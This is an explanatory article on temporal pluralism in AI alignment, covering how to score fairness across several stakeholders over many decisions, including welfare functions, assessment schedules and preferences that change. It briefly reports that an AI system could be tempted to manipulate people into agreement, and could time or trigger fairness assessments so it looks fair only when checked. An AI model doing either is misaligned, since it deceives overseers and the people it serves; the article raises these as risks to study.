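# Temporal Pluralism: Aligning AI with Several Stakeholders Whose Values Change Over Time

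## What temporal pluralism is and where it comes from

Temporal pluralism is the idea that an AI system making many decisions for people who disagree can reflect different people's values at different times, so it should be judged on the whole sequence of decisions and not on each one alone. The standard example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends who often eat out together and like different food. No single booking suits all five. Twenty bookings can suit each friend several times or the same friend every time, and nobody could tell which was happening from one booking.

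Temporal pluralism is an idea from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It belongs specifically to pluralistic alignment, which starts from the fact that those values conflict. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) introduced the name. It is a short position paper without experiments, presented as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The dinner example comes from Martin Lackner's work on repeated voting, and most of the formal framework comes from earlier research on fairness by Klassen and colleagues.

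### States, actions and rewards

A stakeholder is a person or group whom the system's decisions affect and whose values ought to count. The stakeholders here are the five friends. Researchers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, and *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with several stakeholders.

The *state* describes the parts of the present situation that are relevant to the model, such as the date, which restaurants have a free table, and how much money remains in the shared budget. An *action* is a choice the system can make, here a booking. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state (the restaurant may cancel, for instance). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the situation came about. A *trajectory*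 is the full record of states and actions up to some moment, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

What people want enters through *reward functions*. Stakeholder $i$ has a function $R_i(s,a,s')$ that attaches a number to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by way of action $a$. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory gives that stakeholder's total:

$$G_i=\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

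The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and any smaller value makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

In theory, when there is a single stakeholder and an endless series of decisions, some policy that uses only the present state does as well as any policy that uses the history. This no longer holds when the policy must be fair to several stakeholders. Whether it is fair to book the Thai place tonight depends on who got their way in previous weeks, which the present state may not record. Alamdari and colleagues therefore call fairness *non-Markovian*, meaning that it depends on the history.

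### Adding up several people's welfare

Suppose each friend has a score for how well things have gone so far, such as the number of dinners at a restaurant of their preferred type. A social welfare function combines these scores into one number. Alamdari and colleagues list three familiar ones. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the scores. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the minimum, so only the worst-off person matters. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product, which is zero if anyone's score is zero.

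These can lead to quite different bookings. The poster by Klassen and colleagues has a smaller version of the example, in which two friends like one kind of restaurant and a third likes another. Over twelve dinners, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Dinners for the pair's taste | Dinners for the lone friend's taste | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 256 |
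| 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |

The sum is highest when the pair always wins, since each dinner they like pleases two people and every other dinner pleases one. The minimum is highest at an even split, even though two people share a taste. The product is highest at eight to four, which matches the two-to-one ratio of the camps. The product is also useful because its ranking stays the same if one friend reports everything on a scale twice as large, since every product doubles. The same change in scale can alter which option has the highest sum or the highest minimum.

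One formula covers all three functions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give it for a "jury" of $n$ people with utilities $j_1,\dots,j_n$:

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac{j_1^{\,p}+\dots+j_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p},\qquad\text{where } p=1-\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the average, which ranks outcomes just as the sum does. At $\alpha=1$ the expression is undefined, and the $n$th root of the product replaces it. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the value approaches the minimum. Intermediate values give compromises, such as $\alpha=2$, for which the best plan for the three friends is seven dinners to five. Somebody therefore has to choose $\alpha$, which determines how strongly inequality counts against an outcome.

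### Pluralism in a single answer

Sorensen and colleagues, writing mainly about large language models (the systems behind chatbots), asked what it would mean for such a model to be pluralistic. They distinguished three forms of pluralism. A survey by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrates all three with the invented question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

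*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the span of opinions that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply about car-free streets would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. The hard part is deciding which answers belong in that range, because a poor choice leads the model to present a false balance between a serious view and a fringe one.

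*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. If it is asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons about the streets with that priority throughout. Someone still has to decide which perspectives can be requested, and a perspective that the designers define too broadly becomes a stereotype.

*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half the residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should fall in those proportions when it is asked many times. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the model would also express a harmful opinion if enough people held it.

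They expected these definitions to apply to outputs other than text, including actions. The definitions only partly apply when an assistant books dinner for the friends. It cannot book every reasonable restaurant for the same evening, and if it lists them instead, the friends are making the decision. A steerable assistant could book faithfully for whichever friend gave the instructions, but that doesn't settle whose instructions to follow tonight. The remaining form is distributional, and Klassen and colleagues start from it.

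Their simplest answer to who should get their way when is that each stakeholder should be satisfied a fair fraction of the time. This follows directly from distributional pluralism. Suppose a subgroup makes up $n$% of the population and prefers one kind of response, while everybody else prefers others. A distributionally pluralistic model gives the subgroup's response with probability $n$%, so over repeated queries, the subgroup prefers $n$% of its responses on average. An assistant that chose each evening's restaurant by a lottery weighted two to one would, on average, produce the eight-to-four split in the table.

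That holds only on average, though, and under that lottery the lone friend has about a 9% chance of getting none of the first six dinners. Taking turns would avoid this, but it depends on earlier choices, which a model that answers each query independently doesn't take into account.

Klassen and colleagues add two complications. First, some periods matter more than others. A friend who gets her third of the dinners can still fairly complain if hers all fall on Mondays while the other two friends get the Saturdays and birthdays. Second, decisions constrain later ones. If an expensive meal in March uses up the shared budget, the assistant can't book the restaurant that somebody was waiting for in April. Getting the fractions right therefore requires planning, because the system has to stay in states from which it can still satisfy the other people.

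### Three ways in which time enters

Klassen and colleagues describe other temporal problems besides conflict that one decision cannot settle. The first is that preferences change. The Overton window moves, so a model that covered the reasonable opinions of one decade will miss some of those of the next. The AI system may also cause some of this change. A population with less varied preferences is easier to satisfy, and Klassen and colleagues point out that this could give an AI system an incentive to manipulate people into agreement.

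A reward function that scores each step by itself also cannot express preferences about the order of events. For example, one guest may want dessert after the main course and another may want it first. Eating dessert is the same step in both cases, and only what came before it differs. A non-Markovian reward function $R(\tau)$ can express these preferences because it assigns a number to the whole trajectory $\tau$.

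Writing down a number for every possible trajectory is infeasible, so researchers use compact descriptions. One of these is the *reward machine*, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes as a finite state machine that specifies a reward function. It consists of a few nodes connected by arrows, and each arrow carries a condition and a reward. For dessert after the main course, three nodes are enough. The machine starts in a node that stands for "no main course yet". If dessert arrives first, the machine stays there and gives a reward of 0. When the main course arrives, it moves to a second node, also with a reward of 0. If dessert arrives now, it moves to the last node and gives a reward of 1. The current node is the machine's only record of the past, which is enough for this preference.

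Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, with the same expressive power as regular languages. A machine with a fixed number of nodes can therefore count up to a fixed number, but it cannot keep a tally that can grow without limit, such as the running difference between two friends' dinners.

History can matter even when no stakeholder cares about the order of events. Klassen and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis about stakeholders who discount the future at different rates. If one friend cares mostly about this month and another cares about next year almost as much as this month, the balance between their claims shifts as the months go by, so a rule that combines them has to account for how much time has passed. Pitis concludes that the combined reward function must in general be non-Markovian, even when each person's own is Markovian.

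The remaining problem is the one from the dinner table, satisfying different people at different times. Klassen and colleagues call only this problem temporal pluralism, "wherein the system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times". After any one decision, the system may be aligned with only some of the people it serves, but later decisions can make up for that. To judge how well later decisions do this, the paper adapts a scoring rule from fairness research that assesses how each stakeholder is doing at chosen moments and combines the results into one number.

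### A term with two senses

Few researchers have taken up the term. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works that were public by mid-October 2026 and sorted the eligible ones by Sorensen and colleagues' three forms. They counted 4 assignments to Overton pluralism, 16 to steerable and 18 to distributional. They have no temporal category and do not cite the paper by Klassen and colleagues. Works that do cite it mostly do so in passing. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) credits it with the point that pluralistic alignment often concerns a span of time rather than a single decision. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among strategies for steering a model's output during use, although it proposes a way to evaluate decisions.

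Related ideas appear under other names. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that alignment should be assessed over "interaction trajectories" as well as single responses. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) also call pluralism a property of trajectories. But they are concerned with whether a chatbot gives up a reasonable disagreement when its user pushes back. Each conversation has only one user, so no other stakeholders are waiting for a turn.

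The same paper by Vishwarupe and colleagues has a section on "broader temporal and demographic pluralism", which uses "temporal" in a different sense. They read Klassen and colleagues as raising a question about stakeholders whose values shift, since a distribution of responses that was pluralistic at one date may not be so later. That is a fair account of the passage on preference change, but Klassen and colleagues used the term "temporal pluralism" for sharing out satisfaction over time. The term now has a second sense, which is keeping up with people whose values change.

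The second concern has a larger literature, though most of it doesn't use the term. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) asks the reader to imagine that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in building AI, aligned it to their own values, and deployed it as widely as language models are today. If that AI stayed in use, it would hold later generations to a moral consensus that many of them would find repressive. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, warns against assuming that a system's stakeholders and their values will stay the same after its release. It also raises the first concern, noting that satisfying everyone fully is often impossible.

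They are hard to separate in any case. In the example of the three friends and the eight-to-four split, suppose the lone friend loved steakhouses and had her four steakhouse dinners in the spring. In the summer she becomes a vegetarian for moral reasons, and now regrets those meals. The same bookings give the group a Nash welfare of 256 if we use the values she held at the time, when she counted all four dinners as good, and zero if we use her current values, by which none were. Before anyone can say whether the assistant has treated her fairly, somebody has to decide which of her values to use, and as of when.

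## Scoring a whole sequence of decisions

Even if nobody's values change, scoring a sequence of decisions is hard, because two sequences can give everyone the same totals but treat people very differently along the way. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries, A and B. A block plan ships 20,000 doses a month, to A for two months and then to B for two months. A parallel plan ships 10,000 doses to each country every month. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, but under the block plan B has no vaccine until the third month, and people there may fall ill in the meantime. The block plan is also more economical, so a planner who looks only at the final totals has a reason to choose it.

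COVAX, the international programme that distributed COVID-19 vaccines, faced this problem. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took into account what each country had already received from the programme.

### The parts of the score

Alamdari and colleagues score a trajectory with a *fairness scheme*, which consists of three functions, $\langle U, W_{\mathrm{ex}}, B\rangle$.

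The *status function* $U$ takes the trajectory up to some moment and returns one number per stakeholder, measuring how well things have gone for them so far. In the vaccine example, this is the number of doses received. The status could also be the stakeholder's total reward, or a measure of how much they envy the others.

The *filter function* $B$ takes the same trajectory and returns 1 if this is a moment for an assessment and 0 if it isn't.

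The *extended aggregation function* $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ takes the lists of status numbers from all the assessments, in order, and returns a single number, where higher is better. It combines the status numbers of several people at several moments, whereas an ordinary social welfare function such as Nash welfare covers only one moment.

Write $\tau_T$ for a trajectory with $T$ actions and $\tau_t$ for the part of it that ends after action $t$. The score is then

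$$\mathfrak{F}(\tau_T)=W_{\mathrm{ex}}\big(U(\tau_{t_1}),U(\tau_{t_2}),\dots,U(\tau_{t_k})\big)$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the moments at which $B(\tau_t)=1$.

In the vaccine example, we count doses in units of 10,000 and assess once a month. $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ multiplies the two countries' numbers each month and adds up the four products. The block plan passes through (2, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (4, 4) and scores 0 + 0 + 8 + 16 = 24. The parallel plan passes through (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) and scores 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30. If $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ added the two numbers instead, both plans would score 20, because the same number of doses goes out every month. So assessing more often doesn't help unless the aggregation also penalises inequality.

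Because the status numbers are running totals, a dose from the first month counts in all four assessments and a dose from the last month counts in only one. Giving earlier results more weight is reasonable for vaccines, since an early dose protects someone for longer, but it is harder to justify for restaurant bookings.

Alamdari and colleagues name four ways of timing the assessments. *Long-term* assessment uses only the final status numbers. *Periodic* assessment takes place after every $p$ steps, and *anytime* assessment is the case $p=1$. *Bounded* assessment takes place whenever the trajectory meets some condition, for example after every million doses. Assessing less often can be fairer. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers goods to a group of people in rounds. Halfway through a round, it seems to be ignoring the people it has not reached yet.

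### From doses to satisfaction

Klassen and colleagues reused this definition symbol for symbol, but renamed it a *temporal pluralism scheme* and changed the meaning of $U$. In the fairness paper's worked examples and experiments, $U$ counted the doses, doughnuts and loans that people received. In a temporal pluralism scheme, it measures how well the trajectory has satisfied each stakeholder's values. Klassen and colleagues add that $U$ can draw on non-Markovian reward functions, such as the one for dessert after the main course.

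For the five friends and their dinners, $U$ counts each friend's dinners at their preferred type of restaurant, $B$ sets an assessment after every ten dinners, and $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ multiplies the counts for all friends at all assessments. Suppose each friend prefers a different type and there are twenty dinners. If the assistant rotates among the five types, each friend has had two suitable dinners at the first assessment and four at the second, so the score is $2^5\times 4^5=32{,}768$. If it instead gives each friend four suitable dinners in a row, the last two friends have had none at the first assessment, so the score is zero. No later booking can raise it, so from then on the score can't help the assistant choose between restaurants.

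A smaller example shows how much depends on the timing. Ann and Bob have four dinners together and never like the same restaurant. AABB means two dinners that suit Ann followed by two that suit Bob, and ABAB means they take turns. The status numbers count the dinners that have suited each of them so far, with Ann's first.

| After dinner | AABB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
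| 3 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Nash welfare at the end of the sequence is 2 × 2 = 4 for both schedules. Assessing after every second dinner and multiplying all the status numbers together gives AABB a score of 2 × 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 and ABAB a score of 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, which seems right. But with an assessment after every dinner, both score 0, because somebody always has to go first and here Bob has nothing after dinner 1. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high score under anytime assessment may be difficult or impossible to achieve, depending on $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$.

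One remedy is to add 1 to every count before multiplying. AABB then scores 2 × 3 × 6 × 9 = 324, and ABAB scores 2 × 4 × 6 × 9 = 432. Alamdari and colleagues also added 1 inside the Nash welfare when they simulated a doughnut shop with five customers. But the ranking then depends on the scale each person uses. With the added 1, a plan that gives Ann three dinners and Bob one scores 8, and so does the reverse plan. If Ann reports her satisfaction on a scale twice as large, the scores become 14 and 12, so the plan that favours her ranks higher. Without the added 1, the plans would still be tied.

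### Fairness at every step can be unattainable

Another remedy is to tolerate a small lead. Researchers on fair division, who study how to share items that people value differently, call an allocation *envy-free up to one item* if removing one item from the envied person's share would end any envy. If each evening's choice of restaurant counts as an item, ABAB passes after every dinner, because Ann is never more than one evening ahead. AABB fails after dinner 2, because Bob would still envy Ann even if she gave up one of her two evenings.

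Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, require the running allocation to pass this test after every round. They assume that the planner knows in advance which items will arrive and how much everyone values them. An allocation that passes at the end always exists, for any number of people. An allocation that passes after every round always exists for two people, but not for three or more. A known counterexample has three people and 23 items. Deciding whether a particular case has such an allocation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. Even with two people, in some cases every allocation that passes after every round is inefficient, meaning that it could be changed to benefit one person without making the other worse off.

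*Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) distinguishes fairness within each day, fairness of everything allocated up to each day, and fairness overall. It proves that versions of the first two can be guaranteed together for two people. For any number of people, it proves fairness within each day plus a weaker guarantee that holds only overall. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* (Choi and Li, 2026) adds impossibility results for stricter standards. It also shows that a bounded reallocation of items from earlier rounds can remove cycles of envy. This might work for laboratory equipment, but not for meals that people have already eaten.

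These theorems concern envy over items, not scores for values, but they bear on whether a low anytime score is a sign of misalignment. In some situations, no sequence of decisions would have been fair throughout, even with perfect foresight. A real assistant has much less foresight, and when the planner learns what each item is worth only as it arrives, even fairness up to one item at the end is no longer guaranteed.

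### Scoring policies that involve chance

So far the scores are for finished trajectories. A policy can lead to many different trajectories, and Alamdari and colleagues define its score as the average of their scores, weighted by probability. This definition penalizes lotteries. In the example of Ann and Bob's four dinners, with Nash welfare at the end, a coin toss before each dinner has an average score of 3, compared with 4 for any schedule that gives them two dinners each. A single toss that awards all four dinners to the winner scores 0, even though each of them can expect two dinners on average, because the score depends on what each person ends up with and not on whether their chances were equal.

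The scheme can overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose the alternative to the single coin toss is a plan with one dinner for each of them and two evenings at home. The plan scores 1 and the toss scores 0, but if Ann and Bob care only about the number of suitable dinners they can expect, they both prefer the toss. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi turns this into a general objection. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents it, if everyone involved chooses rationally, and the AI system prefers one gamble to another whenever all the people do, then the system must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

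With equal weights, the sum of status numbers is the same for AABB, ABAB and four dinners in a row for Ann. Anyone who thinks these schedules differ in fairness has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Unanimity about gambles is the natural one to drop, because a person who loses a toss gets little comfort from having agreed to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also criticizes preference aggregation, on practical, political and foundational grounds.

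### Who was wronged, and when

$W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ can combine its inputs in different orders. It can combine people first, which means computing one welfare number per assessment and then combining those numbers over time:

$$W_{\mathrm{ex}}(u_1,\dots,u_k)=W_{\mathrm{temporal}}\big(W(u_1),\dots,W(u_k)\big)$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the lists of status numbers. $W_{\mathrm{temporal}}$ could be the average, a discounted sum, the last value, or the minimum, which counts only the worst moment. $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ can instead summarise each person's whole history before comparing people. It can also treat every person at every assessment as a separate individual, so that Ann in March and Ann in April count as two people. Klassen and colleagues do this in the example of the five friends and mention the other orders in a footnote. All these orders give the same result when every step is a multiplication,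 but they differ once the scheme mixes operations.

A third schedule, ABBA, gives Ann the first and last dinners. The table gives scores for an assessment after every dinner. The "people first" column multiplies Ann's and Bob's numbers at each dinner, then adds the products. The "time first" column adds each person's numbers over the four dinners, then multiplies the two sums.

| Schedule | People first | Time first | Overall unfairness to Ann, Bob | Minus the sum of squares |
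|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 6 | 21 | +2, −2 | −8 |
| ABAB | 7 | 24 | +1, −1 | −2 |
| ABBA | 7 | 25 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Combining people first gives ABAB and ABBA the same score, even though they treat Ann and Bob differently. Under ABAB, Ann is ahead after dinners 1 and 3, and Bob is never ahead. Under ABBA, each is ahead once. After dinner 3, one person has two dinners and the other has one, so the product is 2 whoever is ahead, and no later step can recover who it was. Any welfare function that treats people symmetrically, including the sum and the minimum, loses this information.

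Alamdari and colleagues therefore define a measure of unfairness to one stakeholder, which is the distance from the average:

$$\mathrm{unfairness}_i(\tau,t)=U(\tau_t)_i-\mathrm{mean}\big(U(\tau_t)\big)$$

A negative value means that the stakeholder is worse off than average, which may be the opposite of what you'd expect. If three children have 6, 8 and 10 doughnuts, the values are −2, 0 and 2. The sum of a stakeholder's values over all moments is the *overall unfairness* to that stakeholder, and one possible $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ is minus the sum of the squares of these totals. The last two columns of the table show the results. ABBA scores best under this rule because Bob's lead offsets Ann's.

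But adding up unfairness over time lets leads of any length cancel out. If Ann gets a hundred suitable dinners in a row, then Bob two hundred, then Ann another hundred, the overall unfairness to both is zero. This schedule gets the best possible score even though Bob went a hundred dinners without a suitable one and Ann then went two hundred. The total hides how long each person was wronged, and combining people first also hides who was wronged, so a careful scheme would have to track both. There is still a practical reason to combine people first, because the learning algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues propose requires a score of that form.

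Merging people into groups loses information in the same way. In a second simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, a bank lends to four people in two groups of two, and the score at each moment is minus the difference between the groups' numbers of loans. The bank could score perfectly by giving equal numbers of loans to one person in each group and none to the other two people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, treats individual and group fairness as separate questions for this reason. An AI system that lists universities for students who ask might repeatedly leave out one suitable university, which wrongs an individual stakeholder, or it might favour large universities in general, which wrongs a group. For groups, the paper describes a proportional standard, under which stakeholders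 who make up $x$% of the total should be able to influence at least $x$% of the decisions.

### Whether satisfaction can be compared

Every scheme described so far needs different people's satisfaction to be comparable in some way. A dose is the same in country A as in country B, but it is much less clear that one unit of Ann's satisfaction is the same as one unit of Bob's. The dinner examples avoid the problem by counting dinners, which assumes that a suitable dinner is worth the same to everyone. That is a poor assumption if Ann slightly prefers Thai food and Bob has an allergy that leaves him with nothing to eat at most other restaurants. Bachmann and colleagues say that a system that balances interests over time should ideally take their intensity into account, so that it gives priority to the people a decision affects most.

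*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) explains why intensities are hard to obtain. Researchers can try to infer people's reward functions from their behaviour. But multiplying a person's reward function by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ does not change which policy is best for that person. The functions $R$ and $aR+b$ therefore lead to identical behaviour, so observing behaviour cannot determine $a$ and $b$. A score that depends on $a$ and $b$ needs information that the behavioural data do not contain. *Policy Aggregation* lists the fairness schemes among the approaches with this shortcoming, and the two papers share a lead author.

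How bad this is depends on the choice of $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$. Nash welfare is a plain product, which gives the same ranking whatever $a$ is, so it doesn't need a common unit. But it needs a meaningful zero, because $b$ can still change the ranking. The number of suitable dinners has an obvious zero, but satisfaction in general doesn't, and it may be negative. If Ann and Bob both hate how things have gone and each has a satisfaction of −2, the product is 4, the same as if each were at +2.

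Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia propose using percentiles instead. For each person, they measure the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less than the chosen one. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change this fraction. Their "max-quantile" rule picks the policy that makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as $1/e$, or about 37%, of the alternatives.

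They tested this on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses and can monitor only one at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents were on randomly chosen scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. It was 0.44 for the policy with the highest sum of rewards, 0.29 for the policy that was best for the worst-off person, and 0.02 for max-quantile. In the test as a whole, maximising the sum meant almost ignoring one person.

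I would not take this as showing that percentiles solve the problem for temporal pluralism.

The comparison left out policies that maximise the product, which is the rule Klassen and colleagues use in their example. Percentiles remove the intensity of preferences along with the arbitrary scales, so Bob's allergy counts for no more than Ann's mild preference. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia judge a policy by each person's long-run return and don't assess it along the way. If that return is an average, a policy that alternates between Ann and Bob every evening does no better than one that alternates every year.

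The underlying dispute is older than AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. He also held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). According to that article, most theorists have since moved beyond the early negative readings of his theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around the theorem is to use richer information than rankings, including comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) finds the claim that social choice requires such comparisons false if read narrowly but defensible if read broadly.

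Ratings made at different times may not be comparable. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, criticise the standard framework for failing to distinguish a real change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that measures it. If Ann rates her dinners at 8 in January and 5 in June, the dinners may have got worse, she may have become a stricter judge, or her tastes may have changed. A scheme that multiplies her January rating by her June rating has to assume that the two numbers mean the same thing.

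Klassen and colleagues reported no experiments on values. The experiments behind the original fairness scheme used counts of doughnuts and loans, which raise none of these difficulties, so the results are not evidence that the scheme works when $U$ measures satisfaction.

### Who picks the dates

Moving the assessments by one dinner can change the score completely. Taking turns scores 4 if the assessments come after dinners 2 and 4, but 0 if they come after dinners 1 and 3. Somebody has to choose $B$, and Klassen and colleagues don't say who. Alamdari and colleagues want "a trained domain expert who can act in good faith" to design the fairness criteria. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise a related problem in evaluating chatbots, where a rubric that is pluralistic for one population of evaluators may not be pluralistic for another. They call the question central but do not resolve it.

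The definition is easy to abuse without good faith. $B$ can be any function of the history, so it could trigger an assessment only when Ann and Bob are level. AABB then has a single assessment, after dinner 4, and ties with ABAB at 4. Fifty dinners for Ann followed by fifty for Bob would also look perfectly balanced at its only assessment.

The system may be able to influence the timing too. If an assessment follows every million doses, a distributor can avoid it by stopping at 990,000. If $W_{\mathrm{ex}}$ adds up a positive number for each assessment, a system can raise its score by triggering more of them, so Alamdari and colleagues compare such sums only between trajectories of equal length. Agreeing on the dates with the stakeholders in advance would prevent most of this. Unannounced random dates would make it even harder for the system to look fair only on assessment days.

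A scheme must also specify when to start counting. In *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024) describe two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters. Three more courses now need a teacher. They score fairness as 1 minus the gap between the lecturers' course counts divided by the total number of courses. If only this semester counts, splitting the three courses equally scores 1, and giving them all to the lecturer who has taught less scores 0. If the past four semesters count too, the equal split leaves a gap of five courses and scores 0.67, while giving all three to the lecturer who has taught less reduces the gap to two and scores 0.87.

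How much history to include is again a choice. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) contrasts judging each period separately with judging every decision against those of all other periods, and proposes a standard in between. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) recommends discounting the past, so that old gains and losses gradually lose weight, as a compromise between ignoring history and remembering all of it. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) reports results for simulated hiring under different lengths of history and different discounts.

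Torres and colleagues also discount the past, because people tend to attach more importance to recent events. They multiply each semester's courses by a forgetting factor once for every semester that has passed, then calculate how the score changes if the department splits all future courses equally. The score takes 26 semesters to reach 0.99 with a factor of 0.9, five with 0.5, and two with 0.25. They describe this as compensating for the historical unfairness, but the overworked lecturer receives no compensation and has still taught five more courses than her colleague.

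## Whose values, from which time, enter the score

If a person's values change over time, their status number is undefined until somebody specifies which version of the person judges each decision. Suppose Ann wants Thai food for the first two of four dinners and Indian food for the last two, while Bob always wants Indian food. Each person's status number is the count of dinners that suit them, assessed only once, after dinner 4. The table lists Ann's number first and scores four plans by her taste at each dinner, by her initial taste, and by her final taste.

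| Plan | Taste at the time | Ann's first taste | Ann's last taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, Indian, Thai, Thai | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Thai, Thai, Indian, Indian | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Thai, Indian, Indian, Indian | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Indian every time | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |

The top two plans contain the same meals in a different order. Ann gets the right dinner on all four evenings if the plan starts with Thai food, and on none if it starts with Indian food. Only scoring each dinner by her taste at the time gives the two plans different scores. If every dinner is scored by her first taste, both plans have two good dinners, the Thai ones, and if every dinner is scored by her last taste, both still have two, the Indian ones.

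The best plan also depends on the standard. If Nash welfare is calculated from Ann's taste at the time of each dinner, the best plan is one Thai dinner among the first two and Indian food otherwise, which scores 9. If it is calculated from her first taste, the best plan is an even split, which scores 4. If it is calculated from her last taste, the best plan is Indian food every time, which scores 16. An assistant that foresaw the change and scored by her last taste would therefore serve Ann two dinners she didn't want at the time and count both as successes.

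The definition that Klassen and colleagues give for $U$ leaves this open. If the states record the bookings but not Ann's tastes, nobody can compute the column for her taste at the time. Recording her taste at each step, as $\theta_t$, solves that problem. Someone must still say which recorded taste applies to which dinner:

$$U_{\text{Ann}}(\tau_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\theta_{k(t)}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

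Here $k(t)$ is the moment whose taste judges step $t$. The three columns of the table use $k(t)=t$, $k(t)=1$ and $k(t)=T$.

With several assessments, $k(t)=T$ means rejudging the whole past at each one by Ann's taste at that time. Under the plan that starts with Thai food, her status after each of the four dinners is 1, 2, 1 and 2. It falls after dinner 3, an Indian meal that she liked, because her two Thai dinners stop counting that evening.

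### A decision model with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for this situation, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or dynamic-reward MDP. It has the usual states $S$ and actions $A$, and adds a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one comes with its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function

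$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together. The person can therefore change without any help from the system, as Ann does, or because of what the system did.

In this model, any reward function can evaluate any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Ann in her Thai phase has an opinion about dinner 4 that she will no longer hold when dinner 4 arrives.

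A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximises the expected sum of $R_\theta$ over all steps. Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Ann's case is ambiguous even if she dines alone, since one version of her would always book Thai food and the other would always book Indian. If one restaurant served the best Thai and the best Indian food in town, booking it every time would be optimal for both versions, so the change in her taste would not make the case ambiguous.

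A natural response is to make Ann's taste part of the state, which seems to remove the changing reward. "Ann currently wants Thai food" would be a fact about the world, like the date or the budget, and one fixed reward function could give 1 whenever the dinner matches her taste. An ordinary Markov decision process would then be enough.

But writing down that reward function already chooses $k(t)=t$. Carroll and colleagues point out that the enlarged state contains both $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$, the tastes before and after the step, and that nothing in the mathematics requires the designer to use one and ignore the other, let alone to ignore the tastes from every other time. If the designer leaves the choice open, the enlarged model has no defined objective.

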